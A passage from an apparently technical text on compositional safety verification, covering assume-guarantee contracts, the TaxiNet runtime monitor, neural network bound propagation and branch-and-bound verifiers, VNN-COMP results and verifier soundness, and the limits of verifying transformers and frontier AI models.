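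Suppose the car from the first example is doing 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. Its controller brakes fully once the estimated gap falls to 42 metres. The controller's contract is that the car will stop in time if the estimate is always within 2 metres of the true gap. This holds because when the true gap is 40 metres, the estimate is at most 42, so the car is already braking. The sensor's contract is that its error never exceeds 2 metres. An engineer can later replace the sensor without reanalysing the brakes, provided the new one meets the same contract. If its error can reach 3 metres, the car might not brake until the gap is 39 metres, and could hit the truck at 3.2 m/s.

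### The basic rule

This is called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ to mean that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also satisfies property P. The simplest rule is then:

If ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, then ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

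Here "true" means there is no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. In the example, M₁ is the controller and the car, M₂ is the sensor, A is the 2-metre error limit, and P is the property that the car never hits the truck. Proving the second condition is called discharging the assumption.

When an engineer treats a missing variable as a disturbance, the range chosen for it is also an assumption that has to be discharged.

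The rule also requires each output to belong to only one component. *You Assume, We Guarantee* (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 1998) makes this a condition for combining components. This condition rules out the mistake with the two baskets, where each subsystem chose its own setting for the same motor.

### When components rely on each other

The basic rule needs one component whose promise doesn't depend on the other. Often there isn't one. A network may estimate a car's position accurately only while the car is near the middle of its lane, and the car may stay there only while the estimates are accurate. A circular rule would cover this case:

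If M₁ guarantees G₁ assuming G₂, and M₂ guarantees G₂ assuming G₁, then together they guarantee both.

*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) shows that combining components whose promises depend on each other is valid for some promises and invalid for others. Suppose two machines can send messages only to each other, and each promises never to send one if the other never does. It follows that neither ever sends a message, because the first machine to send one would break its promise while the other was still keeping its own.

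Suppose each machine's contract requires it to send a message eventually if the other eventually does. If each waits for the other to go first, both satisfy their contracts and neither ever sends anything, yet the rule lets us conclude that both will send a message.

The first promise is a *safety property*, which means that something bad never happens. If it fails, it fails at a particular moment, so we can ask which component failed first. The second is a *liveness property*, which means that something good eventually happens. We can't ask which component failed first here, because waiting doesn't become a violation at any particular moment.

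In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport give contracts a stricter meaning that makes the circular rule sound. If the assumption has held through step n, the guarantee must hold through step n + 1. The proof is then by induction over time:

1. At the first step, each component must meet its guarantee without relying on the other.
2. If both guarantees have held through step n, both assumptions have too, so both guarantees hold through step n + 1.

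The extra step matters even for safety properties. Suppose two wires copy each other with no delay. Each wire is at 0 whenever the other is, but this doesn't prove that both are at 0, because both could be at 1. Without the extra step, one could "prove" any guarantee by having each component assume its own. Henzinger and colleagues exclude such cases by forbidding circular dependencies between components within a single round of computation.

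Only the assumptions have to be safety properties, so the guarantees can include liveness. Adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, since a deadline is missed at a definite moment. If each machine had to send a message by noon, assuming that the other did too, waiting would break the contract. At noon the other machine wouldn't yet have missed its deadline, so each machine would still be bound by its own promise.

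A proof of Mitchell and Tomlin's conjecture about missing variables would need the same kind of induction.

A failed proof doesn't mean the system is unsafe. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules can't prove every true property of a combined system. It also gives a new rule that can, and an efficient way to turn circular proofs into non-circular ones.

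### Calculating a bound at the interface

Consider a plane that steers along a taxiway using a camera. Let x be its distance from the centre line and y the error in its position estimate, both in metres. A larger error makes the plane stray further, and straying further makes the estimate worse. Suppose the two components' contracts are:

|x| ≤ 0.5|y| + 1

|y| ≤ 0.5|x| + 1

Substituting the second bound into the first gives |x| ≤ 0.25|x| + 1.5, so |x| is at most 2. The same calculation gives |y| ≤ 2.

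If both factors are 1.2 instead of 0.5, the substitution gives |x| ≤ 1.44|x| + 2.2. This is true for every x, so no bound follows. The plane might still stay near the centre line, but these contracts aren't enough to prove it.

A bound follows whenever the product of the two factors, which engineers call gains, is less than 1. With gains of 1.2 and 0.5, the product is 0.6 and the bounds are 5.5 metres for x and 3.75 for y. Control engineers call this requirement a small-gain condition, and *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) cites Kim, Arcak and Seshia's version for contracts.

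In a real system, each component usually responds to the other's previous value, so the starting values matter. With gains of 0.5, two values within 2 metres at one step are within 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 metres at the next, so the induction works if both start within 2 metres. If they start at 10 metres, they can be as large as 6 after one step and 4 after two, so a 2-metre contract is false at first even though the limits shrink towards 2. With gains of 1.2 and both values starting at zero, the limits grow to 1, 2.2 and 3.64 metres over the first three steps and reach 26 metres after ten.

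### Choosing the interface

The limit assumed in a contract must be wide enough for the induction to hold and narrow enough to prove safety. With gains of 0.5, a limit of 1.5 metres fails the induction because values of 1.5 can lead to 1.75 at the next step. A limit of 3 metres passes because values of 3 can lead to at most 2.5. But if the plane has to stay within 2.5 metres of the centre line, a 3-metre contract is too weak to prove that it does.

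The engineer also has to choose how much of the system to include in each piece. Henzinger and colleagues tried to verify a processor that works on three instructions at once, each at a different stage. They started with the output stage alone, but the proof failed because nothing limited the values it read from the registers. They added the registers, and the proof failed again because nothing limited the registers' inputs. By the time the proof succeeded, the piece was as large as the original problem.

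They solved this by writing simplified models of three components by hand. For example, the real circuit that fetches a number has to check whether an unfinished instruction is about to change it. In the simplified model, the circuit just returns the correct number. They could then verify each neighbouring component using the simplified model, and separately verify that the real circuit matched that model.

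They also used the method on a communication protocol with 110 bits of state and a processor design with 67. Checking either design as a whole failed. When they divided the designs, the protocol's largest piece had 75 bits and the processor's had 35. Each bit removed halves the number of possible states, so the processor's largest piece had about four billion times fewer states than the whole design.

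The difficulty is inventing the simplified models. Henzinger and colleagues describe applying such methods to realistic systems as "somewhat of a black art". Lamport also became sceptical, and subtitled his later paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". He and Abadi had already noted that a component used in only one system doesn't need a general contract, since the engineer can verify it against its actual neighbours.

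### Deriving a contract for a neural network

TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network that Boeing used in an experimental system for steering planes along taxiways. It takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller uses these two numbers to steer. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

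Păsăreanu and colleagues verified everything except the camera and the network, and calculated what the network would have to do to keep the plane safe. They divided the taxiway into left, centre and right, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. They first checked that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then derived the assumption as follows:

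1. Let the network report anything at all, and find every sequence of events in which the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
2. Work backward from each failure to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
3. Group together histories that produce the same sequence of estimates, and treat a group as dangerous if any history in it is.
4. Forbid the estimates that lead to danger, and allow all the others.

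This resembles computing a backward reachable tube with the network as the adversary. When the assumption can refer to both the plane's true position and the estimates, the result is the *weakest assumption*: the modelled plane is guaranteed to stay safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

For example, suppose the plane is in the centre and pointing straight, but the network reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, and the plane ends up on the right side of the taxiway, pointing right. Only a left turn can now keep it on the taxiway. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The network's next estimate can therefore safely be slightly wrong about the position or the heading, but not both.

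The resulting assumption has seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and plane in this model. With 101 positions across the taxiway instead of three, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Computing that larger assumption took 82 seconds. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, because the analysis uses only the network's possible outputs.

But the network must still satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that it does, because a proof would require a mathematical model of the camera and of every condition in which it might operate. They instead use the assumption as a *runtime monitor*, which checks each estimate and stops the system if the estimate violates the assumption.

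The monitor can't measure the plane's true position, so a second assumption refers only to the estimates. Leaving the true position out of the interface can make an assumption stricter, sometimes so strict that no network could satisfy it. It worked here because the plane starts from a known position, and the estimates determine every command and therefore every later position in the model. The guarantee therefore depends on the plane moving as the model predicts. If a wheel slips, the monitor may be tracking the wrong position. The proof also treats a stopped system as safe, which is reasonable for a taxiing plane but wouldn't be for one in flight.

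The monitor may also stop the plane often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images. By their figures, when the plane is on the right and pointing right, the network gives one of the three acceptable estimates about 74 percent of the time. Over a long enough trip, the probability that the monitor stops the plane approaches 1, but it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

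Researchers have also tried to verify the whole taxiing loop without a contract, by replacing the camera with a neural network that generates images. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the taxiing problem has been solved in this form, but a similar emergency braking problem is still open. Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) provides a statistical guarantee instead by combining a conformal certificate for a taxiing network with a shield that restricts the plane's actions.

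### Combining probabilities

If each component's contract holds only with high probability, the failure probabilities add up. Suppose a system needs all of its 1,000 components to work, and each fails on at most 0.01 percent of trips. The probability that at least one fails is at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10 percent. This *union bound* holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the bound drops only to 9.5 percent. The probability is much lower only if the components tend to fail on the same trips.

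To keep the total failure rate at 0.01 percent, each component could fail on at most one trip in ten million. By the testing formula for learned controllers, showing this with a one-in-a-million chance of error would take about 138 million failure-free simulations per component.

The confidence in each test also matters. If engineers test 1,000 components independently, each with 99.9 percent confidence, the chance that all 1,000 bounds are correct may be as low as 37 percent.

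*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tracks probability and confidence when contracts are combined. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the combined contract holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool multiplies the two confidence levels, which assumes that the evidence for each contract is independent. For example, if the brakes work in 99 percent of cases and the distance estimate is accurate in 99.5 percent, each with 99.9 percent confidence, the combined contract holds in at least 98.5 percent of cases, with 99.8 percent confidence. A component with a complete proof has a probability of 1, so it doesn't reduce the combined probability.

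Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees accurate readings if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees them if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because two of the three readings are within the allowed error. Vin and colleagues proved this and used simulations only for the remaining conditions. With the same amount of computation, they got a stronger guarantee than by testing the whole system.

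Writing the proofs for this example by hand took a long time. For a drone of similar complexity, Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The theorem prover Lean checked both sets, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote them. However, the test results apply to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

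A change to one component can also invalidate a probability measured for another by changing the second component's inputs. Suppose a network fails on 1 percent of dark images and never on bright ones. If 1 percent of the test images are dark, its measured failure rate is 0.01 percent. An engineer then changes the camera's exposure settings, and half the images become dark. The failure rate rises to 0.5 percent, although the network is unchanged.

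Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a large effect of this kind in TaxiNet. The network classified the plane's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. They calculated the highest probability that the plane strays too far over two consecutive stages of 20 time steps each. In the table, the plane has at least a 90 percent chance of starting in the stated position.

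| Lighting in the two stages | Starts centred and straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Bright and dark images mixed | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The 3 percent figure applies only if the plane is likely to start in the right place. If an earlier stage leaves it on the far right, the risk is about seven times as high, even in good light. Watson and colleagues' rule for joining stages therefore requires the conditions guaranteed at the end of one stage to satisfy those assumed at the start of the next. If this holds and two stages fail with probabilities of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the total probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). For two stages with limits of 3 percent each, the combined limit is about 5.9 percent.

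The figure for mixed images is valid only for the original mix of bright and dark images, so an airport that moved more of its flights to the night would have to measure it again. With separate error rates for bright and dark images, the airport could recalculate the risk without new tests, as long as the images within each group stayed similar.

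## Verifying a neural network layer by layer

Nobody could prove that TaxiNet meets its contract, because nobody can specify the set of all images its camera might take. A proof becomes possible when the inputs can be specified, and the verification problem is to show that a network's output has some property for every input in a given region. For instance, the region could be every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of full brightness in each colour value, and the property could be that the network still recognises the sign.

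Testing can't settle this. A small, 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. Even if each value could only go up, go down or stay the same, there would be about 10^1,466 images to test.

### Why the problem is hard

Each layer of a typical network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes each sum through a simple function. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If every sum kept the same sign throughout the region, the network would be one linear formula there, and checking it would be easy. The difficulty comes from *unstable* neurons, whose sums can have either sign in the region.

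Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete, so a fast method for every network would also solve a famously hard kind of logic puzzle, which asks whether a set of statements can be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds. To encode such a puzzle as a network, let the inputs A, B and C stand for statements and range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the condition "A or B or not C" fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up one such neuron per condition counts the failures. Fractional inputs such as 0.5 could make this count zero without being true or false, so two more neurons per statement compute ReLU(A) − 2ReLU(A − 0.5), which is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these outputs zero solves the puzzle, and a proof that no such input exists shows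 that the puzzle has no solution.

This describes the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks that encode puzzles like this, with up to 100 statements each. Four of the 13 competing tools solved every puzzle.

Layers are natural pieces for the analysis because information flows through them in one direction. A verifier can prove that the first layer maps the input region into some set, then analyse the second layer assuming its inputs lie in that set. This is the basic contract rule, and it involves no circular reasoning. The precision of the analysis depends on how much information about the first layer's outputs the set retains.

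### Intervals and lines

*Bound propagation* pushes guaranteed ranges for a network's values through its layers. The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron.

Suppose a car's distance from the lane centre is x metres, between −1 (left) and 1 (right). A tiny network computes the strength of the steering correction:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Since y is the distance from the centre, it can't exceed 1. But the interval calculation gives a range of 0 to 1 for both a and b, and therefore 0 to 2 for y. The proof fails because the calculation allows the car to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at the same time.

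Linear bounds fix this by keeping a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. If the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. On the interval [−1, 1], the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The bound is loosest at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line's value is 0.5. On [−0.1, 0.1], that gap shrinks to 0.05. A smaller input region therefore helps by narrowing these gaps and by leaving fewer unstable neurons, which are the only ones that need approximation.

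For the steering network, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (−x + 1)/2. When we add these two bounds, x cancels and y is at most 1, which proves the property.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. To get an upper bound, replace each neuron with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
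3. The result is a weighted sum of the values one layer earlier. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left.
4. Find the largest value of this last formula over the input region.

No replacement can lower the expression, so the final bound is never too small. In exact arithmetic, bound propagation can fail to prove a true property but can't prove a false one.

### What is lost between layers

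Suppose two neurons both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the analysis passes only the two neurons' ranges to the next layer, it can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. Both ranges are exact, and all the error comes from discarding the fact that the two neurons are equal. The block method for large linear systems loses precision in the same way.

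Linear bounds keep the connection here, because they express both neurons in terms of x and the difference is x − x. An unstable ReLU weakens it. If two neurons both equal ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, their difference is still always 0. But the verifier has to use the upper line for one and the lower line for the other, and the best bound it can get is

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5

This is better than the bound of 1 from intervals, but it is still wrong by 0.5 for two copies of the same number.

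Linear bounds work well because they keep the layers partly connected. The calculation proceeds one layer at a time, but every bound is expressed in terms of the network's inputs. If an engineer cut the network in two and gave the second half only a box of possible values, the proof would still be sound, but the bounds would be much looser. Repeating the cut at every layer brings back the wrapping effect.

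*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that severe over-approximation leads such methods to make silly mistakes, but that they work well in practice. It also describes a surprising theoretical result that, for any desired function, some network close to it can be verified with intervals alone. Building that network may take exponential effort, so researchers instead train networks to have tight bounds and accept some loss of accuracy.

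### Splitting into cases

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases. Consider another small network, with x again between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output y is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1. We want to prove that y is at most 0.6.

Intervals give a bound of 1. Linear bounds use the upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second, so the result depends on α. The bound is 1 with α = 0 and 3 with α = 1. The best choice, α = ¼, gives 0.75, which still isn't enough.

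We can now split on the sign of the first neuron's input. If x is negative, both neurons output zero, so y is 0. If x is positive, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and the best choice of α for the second, ½, gives a bound of 0.5 on y. In both cases y is below 0.6, so the property holds.

In *branch and bound*, the verifier computes bounds, splits an unstable neuron if the bounds are too loose, and repeats the process in each unresolved case. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case and an exact answer is possible. But n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases, so a network with only 300 neurons could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The method is practical only because good bounds usually resolve most cases early, so better bounds and a better choice of which neuron to split can matter more than faster hardware.

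### How α,β-CROWN works

The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor.

The α in its name is the slope of the lower line. A large network has a separate α for each unstable neuron, and the tool adjusts them all by gradient ascent. Every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the result will still be sound. The Hopf formula has the same property in avoid problems.

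The β brings the case splits into the bound. Suppose the verifier is in the branch where x is positive and has the upper bound −x. Over the whole region from −1 to 1, that bound can be as large as 1, because the region still includes negative values of x. Adding βx for any positive β keeps the bound valid in this branch, since βx can't be negative there. With β = 1 the bound becomes −x + x = 0, which is the correct maximum for the branch. The verifier can therefore run its fast calculation over the original region and still benefit from the split. The same method works for neurons deep inside the network, where the split doesn't correspond to a simple cut through the input region.

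Other parts of the tool reduce the number of cases. It derives extra inequalities, called cutting planes, that tighten the bounds, and for smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a method that discards parts of a region that the bounds have already settled. For example, if y is at most 0.3 + x and must be at most 0.6, only inputs with x above 0.3 can still violate the requirement. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this method cut the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

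### What the tools can verify

VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of its results.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | correct advice over a range of flight conditions | 186 of 186 | 116 s |
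| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | same class for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 | 20 s |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 | 20 min on average |
| Image generator | 0.5 to 68 million | picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 20 of 21 | 17 min on average |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | same label after small changes | 177 of 200 | 100 s |
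| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label after small changes | 160 of 200 | 100 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label after changes of 1/255 | 123 of 200 | 100 s |

Difficulty depends more on the size of the input region, the number of unstable neurons and the kinds of operations than on the number of parameters. The VGG16 network is about 1,900 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved every problem for it. In the image generator, only five input numbers vary. The success rates for the last three rows understate how well the tool would do on ordinary images, because contributors removed the cases that simple linear bounds could prove.

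Case splitting accounts for much of this success. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, using the same software library as α,β-CROWN, but never splits cases. It solved 46 percent of the problems. On the aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139. The original researchers had needed seconds to days for each property, and didn't finish some.

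Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code.

Time remains a limit even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One contributor ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and about 5 percent timed out. Widening one of the networks raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 percent, but the share of test images proved robust fell from 66.0 to 60.3 percent. The wider network may not be less robust, because its timeout rate rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent, which could account for the entire fall in proofs.

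The proof for the sentence classifier covers only part of the system. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network, which has only one hidden layer, classifies those numbers. For each original sentence, the region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for a collection of reworded versions. The proof covers every point in the box, including many that no sentence would produce, but it doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or anything the language model does. Even with this limited scope, 662 of the 1,080 properties turned out to be false.

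### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. The verification competition VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 wrong answers from the tool Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and between one and 14 from each of five others, including one from α,β-CROWN.

These totals combine two kinds of error. An invalid counterexample is only a false alarm, whereas a false proof makes an unsafe network look safe. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, so most of its errors were probably false alarms. False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

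On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This could be a real advance, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on the CIFAR-100 networks it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure for how many of the vision transformer properties have been proved.

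The SoundnessBench benchmark tests verifiers on networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. On its 60 problems, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

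The extra proofs may still have been correct. If a network's largest output is exactly 1, a proof that it never exceeds 1 is correct, but a counterexample with an output of 1.0000005 would also count as valid under the tolerance. For 2026, the organisers decided that a counterexample can show another tool's proof to be wrong only if it violates the property with no tolerance when run on a reference system.

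Most verifiers also prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds them, and the verifier's own calculations may be rounded too. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't say the same for graphics processors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats the network as a C program and analyzes the arithmetic it actually performs. The largest networks in its 912 test problems have 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGG16.

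A more general solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a second, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. It relies on Farkas' lemma. If a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the lemma guarantees that there are multipliers that combine the inequalities into an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding the multipliers may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to require proofs like this eventually.

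### What attention and normalisation do to the bounds

Large language models are *transformers*, which process text as a sequence of tokens. In each attention step, the network compares a token with other tokens to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average information from those tokens. Unlike a ReLU network, which multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, a transformer also multiplies uncertain values by each other.

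Each score is a dot product, a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input. Suppose both factors equal x, which is between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a range of −1 to 1. For a sum of 64 such products, the lower bound is −64, while the true minimum is 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) argues that these dot products strongly affect the final result and that existing linear bounds on them may be too loose for real models.

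Bounding the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, loses more precision. Suppose two tokens both carry the value 10. Their weighted average is 10 whatever the weights are. If the verifier uses only the bounds on each weight, say 0.3 to 0.7, and ignores the constraint that the two weights add up to 1, it computes a range from 6 to 14.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes the error at this step by computing the best possible bound for given ranges of the scores. This is feasible because raising one token's score always pulls the average towards that token's value. The average is therefore largest when tokens with high values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. Sorting the tokens by value leaves only a short list of combinations to check. However, the ranges of the scores may still be far too wide, which an exact calculation at this step can't correct.

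Normalisation can loosen the bounds, but it also limits how loose they can get. GPT-2, an early language model, uses *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the average of a token's d values and divides by their spread. If the bounds allow the spread to be close to zero, the division can greatly magnify a small uncertainty. But the squares of the normalised values always add up to at most d. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this fact to limit each normalised value to between −√(d − 1) and √(d − 1), before the layer's fixed rescaling. This limit applies however deep the network is and however loose the earlier bounds were.

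In the smallest version of GPT-2, d is 768 and the limit is about 27.7. This stops the bounds from growing indefinitely, but it is loose, since a typical normalised value is around 1. Applying the limit to each value separately also permits combinations that can't occur. If one value is 27.7, the other 767 must be close to 0 because the sum of the squares is limited, but separate ranges allow all 768 to be 27.7 at once.

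Verifiers have therefore made progress mainly on small or modified transformers, or on parts of larger ones. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by fixed numbers after training and so adds no difficulty. Some of the competition's image generators also contain transformers. Other work replaces softmax with sparsemax, which permits an exact answer but changes the model.

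The largest models in this group are versions of GPT-2, and the results cover only some of their internal behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies properties of attention in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter version and in one layer of the next size up. It starts from an observation about one input, such as which token an attention head gives the most weight, and proves that it holds for a neighbourhood of inputs. For this property, the token with the highest score also gets the highest weight, so the proof can skip the softmax and show only that no other token's score can overtake it. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) provides certificates for individual attention heads in the 124-million-parameter version.

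A certificate for one head holds only if an assumption about the earlier layers' outputs is true, and the bounds become loose when a verifier tries to prove that assumption. *Vertex-Softmax* notes that, for current large language models, researchers have turned to other kinds of guarantees, such as statistical ones or guarantees for a filter placed around the model. It is also unclear whether a proof about small input changes would capture what makes such a model safe.

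### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Bound propagation treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers, but training gives them structure. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm the weights carry out, and a researcher who understands this structure might be able to prove more with less computation. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list.

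The goal was a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy over all inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee that a property holds for every input. A verifier program takes the weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns the bound. The program has to be correct even if the explanation is wrong, so that a bad explanation gives a weak bound rather than a false one.

Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The most direct proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million possible lists and count the mistakes. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation and would be impossible for long lists.

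Now suppose we know that the model pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A shorter proof could avoid running the model on every list by checking how much more attention the model gives the larger number in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and separately bounding how reliably it copies. However, the proof has to assume the worst case for anything this explanation leaves out, so the guaranteed accuracy will be lower than the true accuracy.

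Gross and colleagues built proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the network and compared their length with the accuracy they guaranteed. Proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, though the researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation might account for most of a weight matrix and leave a remainder that looks like random noise. If the remainder adds 1,000 terms, each of size 0.01 with an unpredictable sign, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.3. But a proof that doesn't examine the individual terms has to allow for a sum of 10. When the result passes through another matrix with its own remainder, the worst-case bounds compound, even though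 the noise hardly affects the real model.

One suggested solution is to assume that the noise behaves typically instead of as badly as possible. This would give much tighter estimates, but they would no longer be sound, because the small terms could all reinforce each other on some rare input, and an adversary could search for it.

The models in the 2024 experiments had a single attention layer, no layer normalisation and none of the ReLU-style layers that make up much of an ordinary transformer. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have since developed the approach further. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it mainly as a way to grade explanations, since the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures how simple the explanation is. That use doesn't require a bound high enough for a safety guarantee.

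## Applying piecewise verification to very large AI systems

Gross and colleagues' transformers were tiny compared with a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models of its time. No known method can push useful bounds through every layer of a frontier model, so a guarantee requires dividing the problem some other way, such as separating the model from the software around it, or one *agent* from another. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or sending emails.

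To split the safety analysis of a car or quadrotor soundly, an engineer needs a model of the dynamics, a formal unsafe set, pieces that depend only on their declared inputs, enforced interfaces, and errors that overstate danger rather than understate it. The table sorts these requirements by how well developers can meet them for frontier AI.

| Requirement | Exists today | Could be built | No known way to do it |
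|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the dynamics | the network's own arithmetic | models of the programs and files an agent can use | a model of how people react to what the AI produces |
| Formal unsafe set | limits on payments, files and network access | limits for particular machines, such as a power grid | a formula for "helps someone build a weapon" |
| Self-contained pieces | network layers, isolated programs | agents whose every channel is listed and controlled | a separable part of the model that settles whether it is honest |
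| Enforced interfaces | sandboxes and permissions, mostly unproved | machine-checked versions of both | a filter that provably passes only harmless advice |
| Errors on the safe side | proofs about small networks and ordinary software | proofs for AI controllers of well-modelled machines | a useful proved bound on a frontier model's behaviour |

### Where frontier models fall short

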